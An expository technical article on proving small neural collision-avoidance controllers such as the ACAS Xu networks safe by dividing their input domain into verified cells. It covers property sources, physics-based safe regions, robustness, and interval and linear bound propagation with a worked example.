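# Proving small neural controllers safe by dividing their whole input domain into verified cells

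## What is divided into cells, and why can a small controller be checked everywhere?

Cell-by-cell verification is a way to prove that a small neural network behaves as intended on every input it can receive. A program divides the whole range of possible inputs into small boxes, called cells, and tries to prove the desired property for each one. If it succeeds for every cell, the property holds for all inputs. The method suits networks that make control decisions from a handful of numbers, such as a distance, an angle and a speed. The best-studied examples are the networks that compress the decision tables of ACAS Xu, an airborne collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

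### From a decision problem to a table of scores

Large commercial aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots of nearby traffic and tells them to climb or descend. Its successor is the ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xa for airliners and ACAS Xu for unmanned aircraft. The early ACAS Xu logic that the networks copy has five possible instructions, called advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The aircraft that receives the advisory is the ownship, and the other aircraft is the intruder. The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

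The designers of ACAS X state the task as a Markov decision process and let a computer work out the rules. Such a process has states (here, where the two aircraft are and how they are moving), actions (the advisories), probabilities for the state one second later, and a reward for each action in each state. In ACAS X, as *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X* explains, a near collision earns a large negative reward and an advisory a small one, so an alert has to buy enough safety to be worth the disturbance. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the calculation that turns these ingredients into scores:

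$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the score of advisory $a$ in state $s$, $R$ is the reward, $T$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes the sums converge. All scores start at zero. Each pass of the update, a technique called dynamic programming, carries the collision penalty one second further back in time, to states that may lead to a collision. For illustration, suppose the penalty is 1 for a near collision and 0.01 for an alert, and that in some state staying silent leads to a near collision with probability 0.06 while a climb advisory always avoids it. Silence then scores −0.06 and the climb −0.01, so the climb is the better advisory.

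The finished table holds a score for every advisory at every point of a grid of states, and the system issues the advisory with the best score. The best score is the highest in the formula above, but the lowest in the ACAS Xu networks that most verification studies use, because their scores have the opposite sign. This makes no substantive difference, but every property of those networks must be stated with that sign in mind.

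### Compressing the table into 45 networks

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the ACAS Xu table for turns. Its grid covers the seven variables that define an encounter and has 120 million points. With five scores at each point, the table holds 600 million numbers and takes up over 2 GB. Dynamic programming first produces a table of hundreds of gigabytes, which the designers thin out by a factor of 180 where the scores vary smoothly. Published sizes differ somewhat. Julian, Lopez and colleagues, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, used a 3.23 GB file, while *CertifAI* (2023), a set of slides from the Toulouse research institute ANITI, gives 4 GB for the table and 3 MB for the networks that replace it.

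All of these sizes are too large for the computers that regulators have certified for flight, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues estimate that a representation under 120 MB would fit on existing equipment. Decision trees of up to 100 MB disagreed with the table's advisory in more than 6% of states. A single neural network with about 600,000 parameters took 2.4 MB and disagreed in about 2% of states.

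The network learns to reproduce the score of every advisory, not just which one is best, because ACAS Xu uses the scores. Sensors are imperfect, so the system keeps a weighted set of possible encounter states and adds up each advisory's scores across them. It can also combine the scores for several intruders. But a network trained only to get the scores roughly right often swaps two advisories with close scores. The training therefore penalises an error more heavily when it makes the best advisory look worse or another look better. The network matched the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time with ordinary squared error, and 90–94% of the time with the uneven penalty.

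The single network was still slow, taking 50 times as long as a table lookup. Julian and colleagues solved this by training 45 small networks, one for each pairing of the five previous advisories with nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Only one network runs for any given state, so a lookup took slightly less time than with the table.

Those two variables select the network, and the other five are its inputs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, take the ranges below from the networks' training data.

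| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles) |
| θ | direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |

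Each network is a ReLU network, in which every hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The resulting function is continuous and consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Julian and colleagues describe six hidden layers of 45 units. *Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the verifier of that name, reports 50 units in each layer, 300 in all, for the version that became the standard test case. That version has 13,305 parameters per network and just under 600,000 for the whole set. At four bytes each, they take up 2.4 MB, which agrees with the "less than 3MB" that Katz and colleagues state. Their nine values for τ, the time to loss of vertical separation, are 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. Bak and Tran print 50 in place of 40, probably by mistake.

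### Prototypes, and the system that regulators approve

The 45 networks are research prototypes that imitate an early version of the table. Bak and Tran call them an "early prototype" in their title, and the ANITI slides call them an "academic" ACAS Xu. RTCA, the American body that writes avionics standards, published the performance standard for the real ACAS Xu in December 2020. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2026), lists that document in its March status report under a technical standard order for detect-and-avoid equipment, signed on 26 February 2026. The algorithm description of the standardised system, whose scope text GlobalSpec reproduces, has one module for climbs and descents and another for turns, and still refers to optimised lookup tables. A proof about the 45 networks therefore covers a well-known test object and does not directly apply to equipment on sale.

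Because parts of the ACAS X family were not public, Julian and Kochenderfer built two open systems modeled on it. One of them, VerticalCAS, issues one of nine kinds of climb and descent advisory each second. Its full table covers 36.4 million states with five variables, including the intruder's vertical speed. The networks assume that the intruder flies level, which removes that variable, and there is a separate network for each previous advisory, which removes another. That leaves three inputs: the difference in altitude (up to 8,000 feet either way), the ownship's vertical speed (up to 6,000 feet per minute either way) and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation (0 to 40 seconds). The nine networks reduce storage from 1.22 GB to 103 KB and give the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time.

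HorizontalCAS issues the same five turn advisories as the ACAS Xu prototype. Julian and Kochenderfer fix the ownship's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, which leaves distance, bearing and relative heading as inputs.

| | ACAS Xu prototype | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 45 | 9 | 40 |
| Continuous inputs to each | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Hidden layers | 6 of 50 units | 5 of 25 units | 5 of 25 units |
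| Advisories | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Best score | lowest | highest | highest |

Having fewer inputs makes both systems far easier to cover with cells, but a proof for HorizontalCAS holds only for one pair of speeds, and a proof for the VerticalCAS networks holds only for intruders in level flight.

### What simulation leaves unchecked

The table's 120 million entries determine everything it can do, because a state between grid points takes the scores of the nearest one. A network instead computes scores for any real-valued inputs within its ranges. Julian and colleagues compared the network with the table at all 120 million grid points, which shows how well the network learned those points but not what it does between them.

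Simulation has the same gap. It gives useful estimates of how often things go wrong across a chosen mixture of encounters, but it cannot show that a given kind of error never happens. Julian and colleagues tested the original single network in 1.5 million simulated encounters with varied geometry and sensor noise, and its probability of an NMAC was 1.27 in 10,000, against 1.55 for the table. The final set of 45 networks had a narrower lead over a revised table in 10 million encounters, and it reversed the direction of its turns slightly more often.

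Simulation leaves wide gaps between tested states. If each of the 1.5 million encounters lasts 100 seconds and calls the network once a second, the simulations test 150 million inputs. Spread evenly over the five inputs of a single network, these would give each input about 43 different values. Neighbouring test distances would be about 1,400 feet apart, although an NMAC happens within 500 feet, and neighbouring bearings would be more than 8 degrees apart. Real simulations spread their points less evenly and across many networks. Bak and Tran later found collisions in the prototype even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight.

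### Boxes that tile the domain

A proof closes the gaps by covering every point in a region at once. The region to cover is the operating domain, the full set of inputs for which the controller is meant to work. For one ACAS Xu network, the domain is a five-dimensional box whose sides are the five ranges in the table above. The whole system has 45 such boxes, one for each network. A cell is a smaller box inside the domain, with its own lower and upper limit for each input. A property is a statement about the network's output that must hold for every input in a cell, for example that the best-scoring advisory is never a strong turn.

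Katz and colleagues tried to check this for one network, the one used when the previous advisory was clear of conflict and τ = 100 seconds. With 100 seconds left before the aircraft lose vertical separation, a strong turn is unnecessary. They gave their verifier the entire operating domain as a single query, and it ran out of time. Dividing the domain replaces one query that is too hard with many easier ones. The picture below illustrates this by varying two inputs, distance and bearing, while the other three stay fixed. The outcomes shown are made up.

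```
 bearing (rad)
   +π  +---------+---------+-------------------+
       |         |         |                   |
       |    A    |    B    |                   |
       |         |         |                   |
    0  +---------+---------+         D         |
       |                   |                   |
       |         C         |                   |
       |                   |                   |
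   −π  +-------------------+-------------------+
       0       15,190    30,380             60,760
                     distance (ft)
```

The verifier starts with the whole rectangle and cannot prove the property there. It cuts the rectangle in half at 30,380 feet and proves the property on the far half, D. It cannot prove the property on the near half, so it cuts that at bearing zero and proves it on C. It then cuts the remaining piece at 15,190 feet and proves the property on both A and B. The four boxes cover the whole rectangle, so every input lies in at least one of them. For example, a distance of 20,000 feet and a bearing of 1 radian falls in B. The network never advises a strong turn anywhere in B, so we know it does not advise one there without running it on that input. A point on a shared edge belongs to two boxes, and the property is proved on both.

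A cover is a set of cells whose union is the operating domain, and it is complete when the verifier has proved the property on every cell. If the verifier had failed on cell A, the proofs for B, C and D would still hold, and the property would remain unproved only for inputs in A. Cells can differ in size, so the verifier can use large ones where the network's scores are far apart and small ones where two advisories nearly tie.

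Dividing the whole input domain into cells is practical only because these controllers have so few inputs. Halving every input range once gives 32 boxes for five inputs, but for a small greyscale picture of 784 pixels the number of boxes has 237 digits. The networks are also small, and their inputs are physical quantities with known limits, so the domain is bounded.

All of this depends on the program that proves each cell. A method is sound if it never reports a cell as proved when the property fails somewhere inside it. One sound method computes guaranteed limits on the network's scores over the cell and returns "unknown" when those limits are too loose to decide. A complete verifier, given enough time, always either proves the property on the cell or returns an input that violates it. A verifier does not have to be complete to produce a complete cover, because one that often returns "unknown"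 can still finish by cutting cells further, as long as the property holds with some margin.

Katz and colleagues prove that the Reluplex procedure is sound and complete. Their program, however, uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, with checks that keep the rounding error small, and they acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

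## What must be proved about each cell?

A verifier checks each cell against a stated property, so even verified cells that cover the whole domain guarantee only that property. Many properties apply to only part of the operating domain. Engineers have drawn properties from four sources: rules they write by hand, the lookup table that the network imitates, the physics of aircraft motion, and the expectation that small changes in the inputs have small effects.

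### Ten hand-written rules

The best-known properties are the ten rules for the ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues published in *Reluplex*. Rule 3 concerns an intruder that is almost straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. It applies to every input that satisfies

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{own} \ge 980,\quad v_{int} \ge 960$$

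and it requires that clear of conflict does not have the lowest score, which in these networks is the best one. The verifier looks for a counterexample: an input in this box that gives clear of conflict a score no higher than any of the other four. These conditions are all linear inequalities, so the verifier adds them to the equations that describe the network and searches for a solution. If it proves that there is none, the rule holds at every point of the box.

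Rule 5 applies when the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, 0.2 to 0.4 radians to the left of the ownship's nose, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction (ψ within 0.005 radians of −π), with neither aircraft faster than 400 feet per second. A strong right turn must then have the best score, so the verifier has to rule out four cases, one for each other advisory that could score better. Rule 7 is the ban on strong turns described earlier, and its box is the entire operating domain.

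The table below gives all ten rules and the 2017 results. The third column is the volume of each rule's box as a fraction of the whole domain, calculated from the input ranges given earlier.

| Rule | Situation and requirement | Share of domain | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: clear of conflict scores at most 1,500 | 1 in 5,000 | 45 | holds on 41, timeout on 4 | 110 |
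| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict is not the worst choice | 1 in 5,000 | 36 | holds on 1, fails on 35 | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: clear of conflict is not best | 1 in 40 million | 42 | holds | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: clear of conflict is not best | zero (ψ is exactly 0) | 42 | holds | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near, on the left: strong right is best | 1 in 176 million | 1 | holds | 5.4 |
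| 6 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict is best | 1 in 2,000 | 1 | holds | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | all of it | 1 | timeout | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous weak left: clear of conflict or weak left is best | 1 in 920 | 1 | fails | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous weak right: strong left is best | 1 in 32 million | 1 | holds | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away, previous strong left: clear of conflict is best | 1 in 29,000 | 1 | holds | 5.5 |

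The program checked 171 combinations of rule and network. The rule holds in 130 and fails in 36, and the program ran out of time on the other 5. The searches that finished took about 244 hours, though verifiers have become much faster since.

The two failures had different causes. Rule 2 failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues concluded that the networks were behaving acceptably, so the fault lay in the rule. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so one that has just advised a turn may keep doing so even when the intruder is far away. Rule 8 failed because the network was wrong on the counterexample, where it disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team planned to remove it by retraining. A counterexample shows only that a network and a property disagree, and someone still has to decide which is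 wrong.

### Why ten rules are too few

The ten rules are a poor basis for certification, mainly because they leave nearly all of the domain unconstrained. Forty of the 45 networks are covered only by rules 1 to 4. Rules 1 and 2 share a box covering about a five-thousandth of the domain, and neither determines which advisory the network gives. A network can score clear of conflict below 1,500, or avoid ranking it worst, and still advise a turn. Rules 3 and 4 do exclude an advisory, but rule 3 applies only in a tiny box and rule 4 only on a slice with no volume.

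The boxes are also narrower than their descriptions suggest. Rule 6 is meant to cover distant intruders, which need no advisory, but its box includes only headings within 0.3 degrees of directly opposite the ownship's. It therefore excludes a distant intruder on a crossing course. Rule 3 covers a band of distances only 300 feet wide. At the speeds it specifies, the aircraft close at more than 1,900 feet per second and cross the band in about a sixth of a second. The system chooses an advisory once a second, so in most such encounters the network never runs while the aircraft are in the band. Rule 5 applies when the intruder is within 400 feet and vertical separation is already gone, so the near collision has already happened.

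This is not a serious fault in the 2017 rules, since their purpose was to test a verifier. More rules of the same kind would help only if engineers knew the right advisory for every part of the domain. The designers of ACAS X computed the lookup table to provide those advisories, so one fuller property is agreement with the table, meaning that any advisory the network gives in a cell must be one that the table also gives in that cell.

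The table may itself be wrong. Agreement with it also concerns only single decisions, whereas a collision results from many decisions and the motion between them. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) argue in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that no property of a network alone can justify the safety of the controlled system, because such a property leaves out how each decision changes the next state. They therefore include the physics in the property.

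### Safe regions from aircraft motion

The physics comes from a model in which both aircraft fly straight when seen from above. The intruder keeps a constant vertical speed, while the ownship may change its vertical speed to follow advisories. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) uses this model to work out each advisory's safe region, which is the set of intruder positions from which following the advisory cannot lead to a near collision.

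Take an advisory to climb at $v_{lo}$ or faster, given to an ownship whose current vertical speed $v$ is lower. The pilot accelerates upwards at $a$ or more, where $a$ is a quarter of gravity for an ordinary advisory. If the pilot reacts at once, the ownship's height after $t$ seconds is at least

$$h_n(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac{a}{2}t^2 & \text{while } t < (v_{lo}-v)/a \\[4pt] v_{lo}\,t - \dfrac{(v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

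The first line is the curve while the ownship speeds up, and the second is the steady climb. Let $r$ be the horizontal distance to the intruder, $r_v$ the closing speed and $h$ the intruder's height relative to the ownship's starting height, with the intruder level. The advisory is safe if, at every moment $t$,

$$|r - r_v t| > 500 \quad \text{or} \quad h < h_n(t) - 100$$

so that the intruder is always either far enough to the side or far enough below. Positions above the curve do not count as safe, because the pilot is free to climb faster than the advisory asks.

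For example, suppose the ownship is flying level at the intruder's height and receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. It reaches that speed after 3.1 seconds, when it has climbed 39 feet, and has climbed 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. The advisory is safe if the aircraft stay more than 500 feet apart horizontally for at least that long. The full model allows the pilot up to five seconds to react and assumes worst-case motion in the meantime, so the required time is considerably longer.

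Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, prove the guarantee as a theorem with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. If every advisory satisfies its safe-region condition when the system issues it, no near collision occurs, however many advisories follow one another. The theorem does not depend on any version of the ACAS X table, so engineers can reuse it when the table changes.

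The 2015 team compared these regions with the table from run 13, a development version of ACAS X for airliners. The larger part of the table has 38 million grid points. The team checked whether the table's advisory was safe at each grid point. Parts of the table passed, but in other parts they found situations where following the advisory could lead to a near collision, and they reported these to the developers. A network that copied the table perfectly would give the same advisories in those situations.

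But some mismatches are not dangerous. The 2015 condition rejects any advisory that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it forever, even if ACAS X would correct it a few seconds later. The 2016 paper therefore adds a looser condition, which accepts an advisory as "safeable" if a later one can still make the encounter safe. Clear of conflict needs similar treatment because it requires nothing of the pilot. The 2015 model counts it as safe only if some other advisory will still be safe one second later.

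Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, turned this condition into a property of neural networks. They used an early version of VerticalCAS with nine networks, each with six hidden layers of 45 units and four inputs, including the intruder's vertical speed. The property is that whenever some advisory is safeable, the network issues a safeable one. It applies everywhere except where no advisory can help, for instance when the aircraft are level, head-on and too close to manoeuvre. If it held throughout, an encounter that began in a safeable state would never become a near collision, provided the aircraft behaved as modelled.

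Reluplex accepts only straight-edged regions, but the safeable regions have curved edges, so Julian and colleagues had to convert them before checking the property. They first divided the ownship's vertical speed into 100 bands of 2 feet per second and used the worst speed in each band. They then replaced each curve with straight segments, always erring towards a larger unsafe region. Finally, they cut the regions into slices of time, each bounded by one straight line above and one below. This produced 42,032 queries, which took 11 hours on nine parallel threads.

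Reluplex found counterexamples in 3,957 queries, or 9.4% of them (the paper prints 9.14%). A query counts once whether its slice holds one bad input or millions, so this figure is not the share of states that are unsafe. Replacing the curves with straight segments explains few of the counterexamples. In a further 143,048 queries, Julian and colleagues varied the length of the segments from an eighth of a second to two seconds, and made the unsafe region slightly too large or slightly too small. The number of counterexamples stayed near 16,600 throughout. In about two thirds of the original 3,957, the network advised clear of conflict when it should have issued another advisory.

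Many of the other counterexamples lay on the boundary between two advisories, and they show a problem with the property itself. In some places, the region where only a climb is safeable touches the region where only a descent is safeable at a single point. To satisfy the property, the network must switch advisories at exactly that point. A network that approximates a table will switch slightly to one side, and the verifier will correctly report a violation. Dividing the cells further cannot remove these counterexamples, because the property does fail there. Julian and colleagues suggest checking only the states in which at least two advisories are safeable, which gives the network some room to switch. That would make the property possible to satisfy, but it would also leave out a strip of states next to the dangerous ones, where the choice of advisory matters most.

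### From a proved envelope to a property of the network

Teuber and colleagues give a general recipe for deriving such properties. It starts from a control envelope, a set of rules that permits several decisions in each state and has a proof that any permitted decision keeps the system safe. They write the proved statement as

$$\phi \rightarrow [(\alpha_{ctrl};\, \alpha_{plant})^*]\,\psi$$

Here $\phi$ describes the allowed starting states, $\alpha_{ctrl}$ is any decision that the envelope permits, $\alpha_{plant}$ is the motion until the next decision, and $\psi$ is the safety condition. The star means that the decision and the motion repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean that $\psi$ holds after every possible sequence of these repetitions.

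This proof gives two formulas. The invariant $\zeta_s$ describes a set of states that contains all the starting states and that the system never leaves while it obeys the envelope. The second formula, $\zeta_c$, describes which decisions the envelope permits in each state. The network's decision must satisfy $\zeta_c$ in every state that satisfies $\zeta_s$, so the verifier searches for a state that satisfies $\zeta_s$ in which the decision violates $\zeta_c$.

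If there is no such state, the system is safe for unlimited time, by induction. The system starts in a state that satisfies $\zeta_s$, and the envelope permits the network's decision there, so the state after the motion also satisfies $\zeta_s$ and the same reasoning applies again. Methods that follow the closed loop forward from a set of starting states usually guarantee safety only for a fixed number of seconds.

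A simple example is a car following another that drives at constant speed. The invariant is that the gap is long enough for full braking to prevent a crash, or $p \ge v^2/2B$ for a gap $p$, a closing speed $v$ and a maximum deceleration $B$. With the value $B = 100$ that Teuber and colleagues use, a closing speed of 20 requires a gap of at least 2. The envelope always permits full braking, and permits other accelerations only if the gap will still be long enough at the next decision. When they checked a network with 256 hidden units against this envelope, about 3% of its inputs led to unsafe actions, some of which caused crashes. They then retrained it, with some training runs started in the unsafe regions, and proved in about two minutes that the new network was safe except at very small gaps, where a backup controller could take over.

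They also trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. It completed 30,000 evaluation steps without a crash, but verification found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The training had used uniformly random gusts, which almost never form the dangerous sequences.

For collision avoidance, Teuber and colleagues used the envelope and invariant that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved. The resulting properties are much more complicated than the ten hand-written rules. Each contains up to 112 distinct conditions, some of them polynomial because the aircraft's path is curved. Standard verifiers accept only linear conditions, so the team's program, N³V, replaces the curves with straight pieces and divides the problem into thousands of linear queries. A second program checks each apparent counterexample against the exact curves. Without this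 check, the proof for one of the networks would have failed.

The N³V study covered eight of the nine VerticalCAS networks for intruders in level flight, over the full range of altitudes and vertical speeds and from 6 to 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The two networks used after the advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" satisfied the property, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six did not, and N³V listed between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions for each. In one example, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and the network reversed it to a strong descent. A near collision followed six seconds later, although a different advisory would have avoided it. When the intruder was itself climbing or descending, even the two safe networks had counterexamples.

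Like earlier work, the check behind the two successes ignored clear-of-conflict advisories, so it shows only that the two networks' other advisories never lead to a collision. It cannot detect a network that gives clear-of-conflict when a maneuver is needed. That was by far the most common error in the study by Julian and colleagues, although they tested different networks.

### What a fuller property has to trust

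Properties like these constrain almost every state in which a decision matters, but they rest on a model of how aircraft and pilots behave. KeYmaera X checks the algebra, but no program checks that real encounters match the model's assumptions. Both Jeannin papers acknowledge the limits of their models. Neither aircraft ever turns, and the intruder also keeps a constant vertical speed, so it cannot be carrying a collision avoidance system of its own. The 2015 version also assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, whereas ACAS X was designed for noisy sensors. The envelope covers only climbs and descents, so it cannot supply a property for the turn advisories of the 45 ACAS Xu networks.

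Each source of properties therefore requires a different kind of trust. An engineer can judge within a minute whether rule 3 is sensible, but the rule covers almost none of the input domain. Agreement with the table covers the whole domain, but its value depends on the table. An envelope gives the strongest conclusion, but nobody can judge a formula with 112 conditions by eye, so a regulator has to examine the model behind it. That is more work than reading ten rules, but each model needs examining only once, and engineers can reuse the result for every network they retrain. For a system meant to prevent collisions, the envelope seems the better choice, with the hand-written rules kept as a check on whether the model makes sense.

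### Stability under small input changes

The network should not react strongly to small changes in its inputs, such as those from imperfect sensors. Proving this property requires neither a reference nor a model of motion. In the local version, the verifier takes one input and proves that the best advisory stays the same when each input value changes by at most some radius. Because the inputs are in feet, radians and feet per second, a single radius makes sense only if they are first put on a common scale.

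Katz and colleagues tested this on one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points, with radii from 0.01 to 0.1. At three of the points, the advisory was stable at every radius. At the other two, it was stable at 0.025 but not at 0.05. Larger boxes took much longer to prove. At the fifth point, the time rose from 6 seconds at radius 0.01 to about 4 hours at radius 0.1. The proofs cover only the boxes around these points, not the rest of the domain.

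Nor can the same requirement extend to every input. If a network ever gives two different advisories, there is a decision boundary between them, and an input close enough to that boundary will always have a neighbour with a different advisory. The version for the whole domain therefore limits the change in scores. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, define it for a box of inputs $\Omega$, which can be the entire operating domain. A network $N$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-globally robust in its output $\ell$ if

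$$\forall\, y, \hat{y} \in \Omega:\quad \|y - \hat{y}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; |N_\ell(y) - N_\ell(\hat{y})| \le \delta$$

In words, two inputs that differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every value have scores that differ by at most $\delta$. If this holds for all five scores, an advisory that leads the next best by more than $2\delta$ at one input remains the best at every input within $\varepsilon$, because moving to such an input can worsen its score by at most $\delta$ and improve any other by at most $\delta$.

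This property is hard to prove because it compares two runs of the network. Katz and colleagues encoded two copies side by side, which doubles the number of hidden units, and succeeded only on small networks. Fukuda and colleagues instead follow the difference between the two runs from layer to layer. If the difference at a unit's input can range from −1 to 1, the method's linear bounds allow the two outputs to differ by up to 0.5 even when the input difference is 0 and the outputs must be equal. Treating positive and negative differences as separate cases removes this error. On 817 problems, from ACAS Xu and several image-recognition tasks, this splitting solved more problems, and solved them faster, than splitting on the state of single units. The method is incomplete, so it can fail to prove a property that is true.

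A complete proof of global robustness would not show that the advisories are right, since a network that always outputs "clear of conflict" with constant scores passes for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Robustness is still useful alongside a safe-region property. The safe-region proofs above assume exact measurements, so they do not exclude a network that can give a safe advisory for the exact state and a dangerous one for the slightly wrong state that its sensors report.

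## How is a cell proved, and when is it split?

A verifier uses bound propagation to check a cell, because the cell contains infinitely many inputs and it cannot run the network on all of them. It starts with the cell's lower and upper limits for each input variable and carries these limits through the network one layer at a time. The resulting limits on the output scores hold everywhere in the cell. If they are too loose to prove the property, the verifier cuts the cell in two and repeats the calculation on each half.

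A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show the whole procedure:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad -1 \le x \le 2$$

The property to prove is that $f(x) \le 1.5$ on the whole domain. The function is 0 for negative $x$, equals $x$ between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 for larger $x$. Its maximum is therefore 1, and the property holds by a margin of 0.5. Nobody can read off the maximum of a 300-unit network this way, so the verifier has to work from bounds. Below, $p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $q = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, so $f = p - q$.

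### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, keeps one range of numbers for each unit. A weighted sum is largest when every value with a positive weight is at the top of its range and every value with a negative weight is at the bottom, and smallest in the opposite case. The ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

On the domain $[-1, 2]$, $p$ lies between 0 and 2. The input to the other unit, $x - 1$, lies between −2 and 1, so $q$ lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the smallest $q$ from the largest $p$ gives 2, which is a valid upper bound on $f$ but is too high to show that $f$ stays within 1.5.

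The bound is loose because $p$ reaches 2 only at $x = 2$, while $q$ is zero only for $x \le 1$, so no input gives both values. Interval arithmetic treats the two ranges as unrelated. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, explain that the error grows with depth because the box of ranges at each layer includes combinations of values that no input can produce, and the next layer's ranges have to allow for them too.

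### Comparing two scores

The same looseness matters for rules about advisories, because they all compare scores. Suppose that in some cell advisory A scores between 10 and 20 and advisory B between 8 and 18. The ACAS Xu networks choose the advisory with the lowest score, and these ranges allow A to score 10 while B scores 18. But if the two scores rise and fall together, A may be 2 points higher than B at every input and never be chosen.

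So the verifier bounds the difference directly. "Advisory A never beats advisory B" means that

$$m(x) = y_A(x) - y_B(x) \ge 0$$

for every input $x$ in the cell, where $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the two scores. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, build the subtraction into the network as an extra final layer with a single output. The task is then to decide whether the smallest value of one number, the margin $m$, is negative. In the worked example the margin is $1.5 - f(x)$.

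A rule that involves several advisories needs several margins. "Strong right is best" needs four, which the verifier can prove one at a time. "Clear of conflict is not best" requires only that some other advisory scores lower, so the verifier can accept a cell as soon as it finds one advisory that scores lower than clear of conflict throughout. If a left turn scores lower in one part of the cell and a right turn in another, neither margin is positive everywhere. The verifier must then split the cell or, as Bunel and colleagues do, add units that compute the maximum of the margins and bound that maximum.

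### Linear bounds

To keep track of how the units depend on each other, a verifier can bound each one by straight lines in its input instead of by fixed numbers. If a unit's input $z$ is never positive in the cell, the unit outputs exactly 0, and if $z$ is never negative, it outputs exactly $z$. Only an undecided unit, whose input ranges from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, needs an approximation:

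$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. The lower line passes through the origin and is a valid bound for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

In the example both units are undecided on $[-1, 2]$. The upper line for $p$ is $\tfrac{2}{3}(x+1)$ and the lower line for $q$ is $\alpha(x-1)$, so

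$$f(x) \;\le\; \tfrac{2}{3}(x+1) - \alpha(x-1)$$

With $\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}$ the terms in $x$ cancel and the bound is $\tfrac{4}{3}$ everywhere. That is below 1.5, so the whole domain passes as a single cell.

Whether the proof succeeds depends on the slope $\alpha$. The right-hand side is a straight line, so its largest value is at one end of the domain, either $2\alpha$ at $x = -1$ or $2 - \alpha$ at $x = 2$. Slopes from 0.5 to 0.75 prove the property, and slopes outside that range do not. Verifiers choose the slope in different ways.

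| Lower slope for $q$ | How a verifier arrives at it | Upper bound on $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | DeepPoly: 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines | 2 |
| 1/3 | Neurify: the same slope as the upper line | 5/3 |
| 2/3 | α,β-CROWN: adjusts the slope to improve the final bound | 4/3 |

Singh, Gehr and colleagues published the bounding method DeepPoly in 2019, and Neurify is the 2018 successor to the verifier ReluVal. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial on α,β-CROWN, where α is this adjustable slope. DeepPoly's fixed choice of slope fails here only on the undivided domain. If the verifier cuts at 0.5, DeepPoly's rule gives slope 1 on the right half, where the bound becomes $x - (x-1) = 1$, and two cells are enough.

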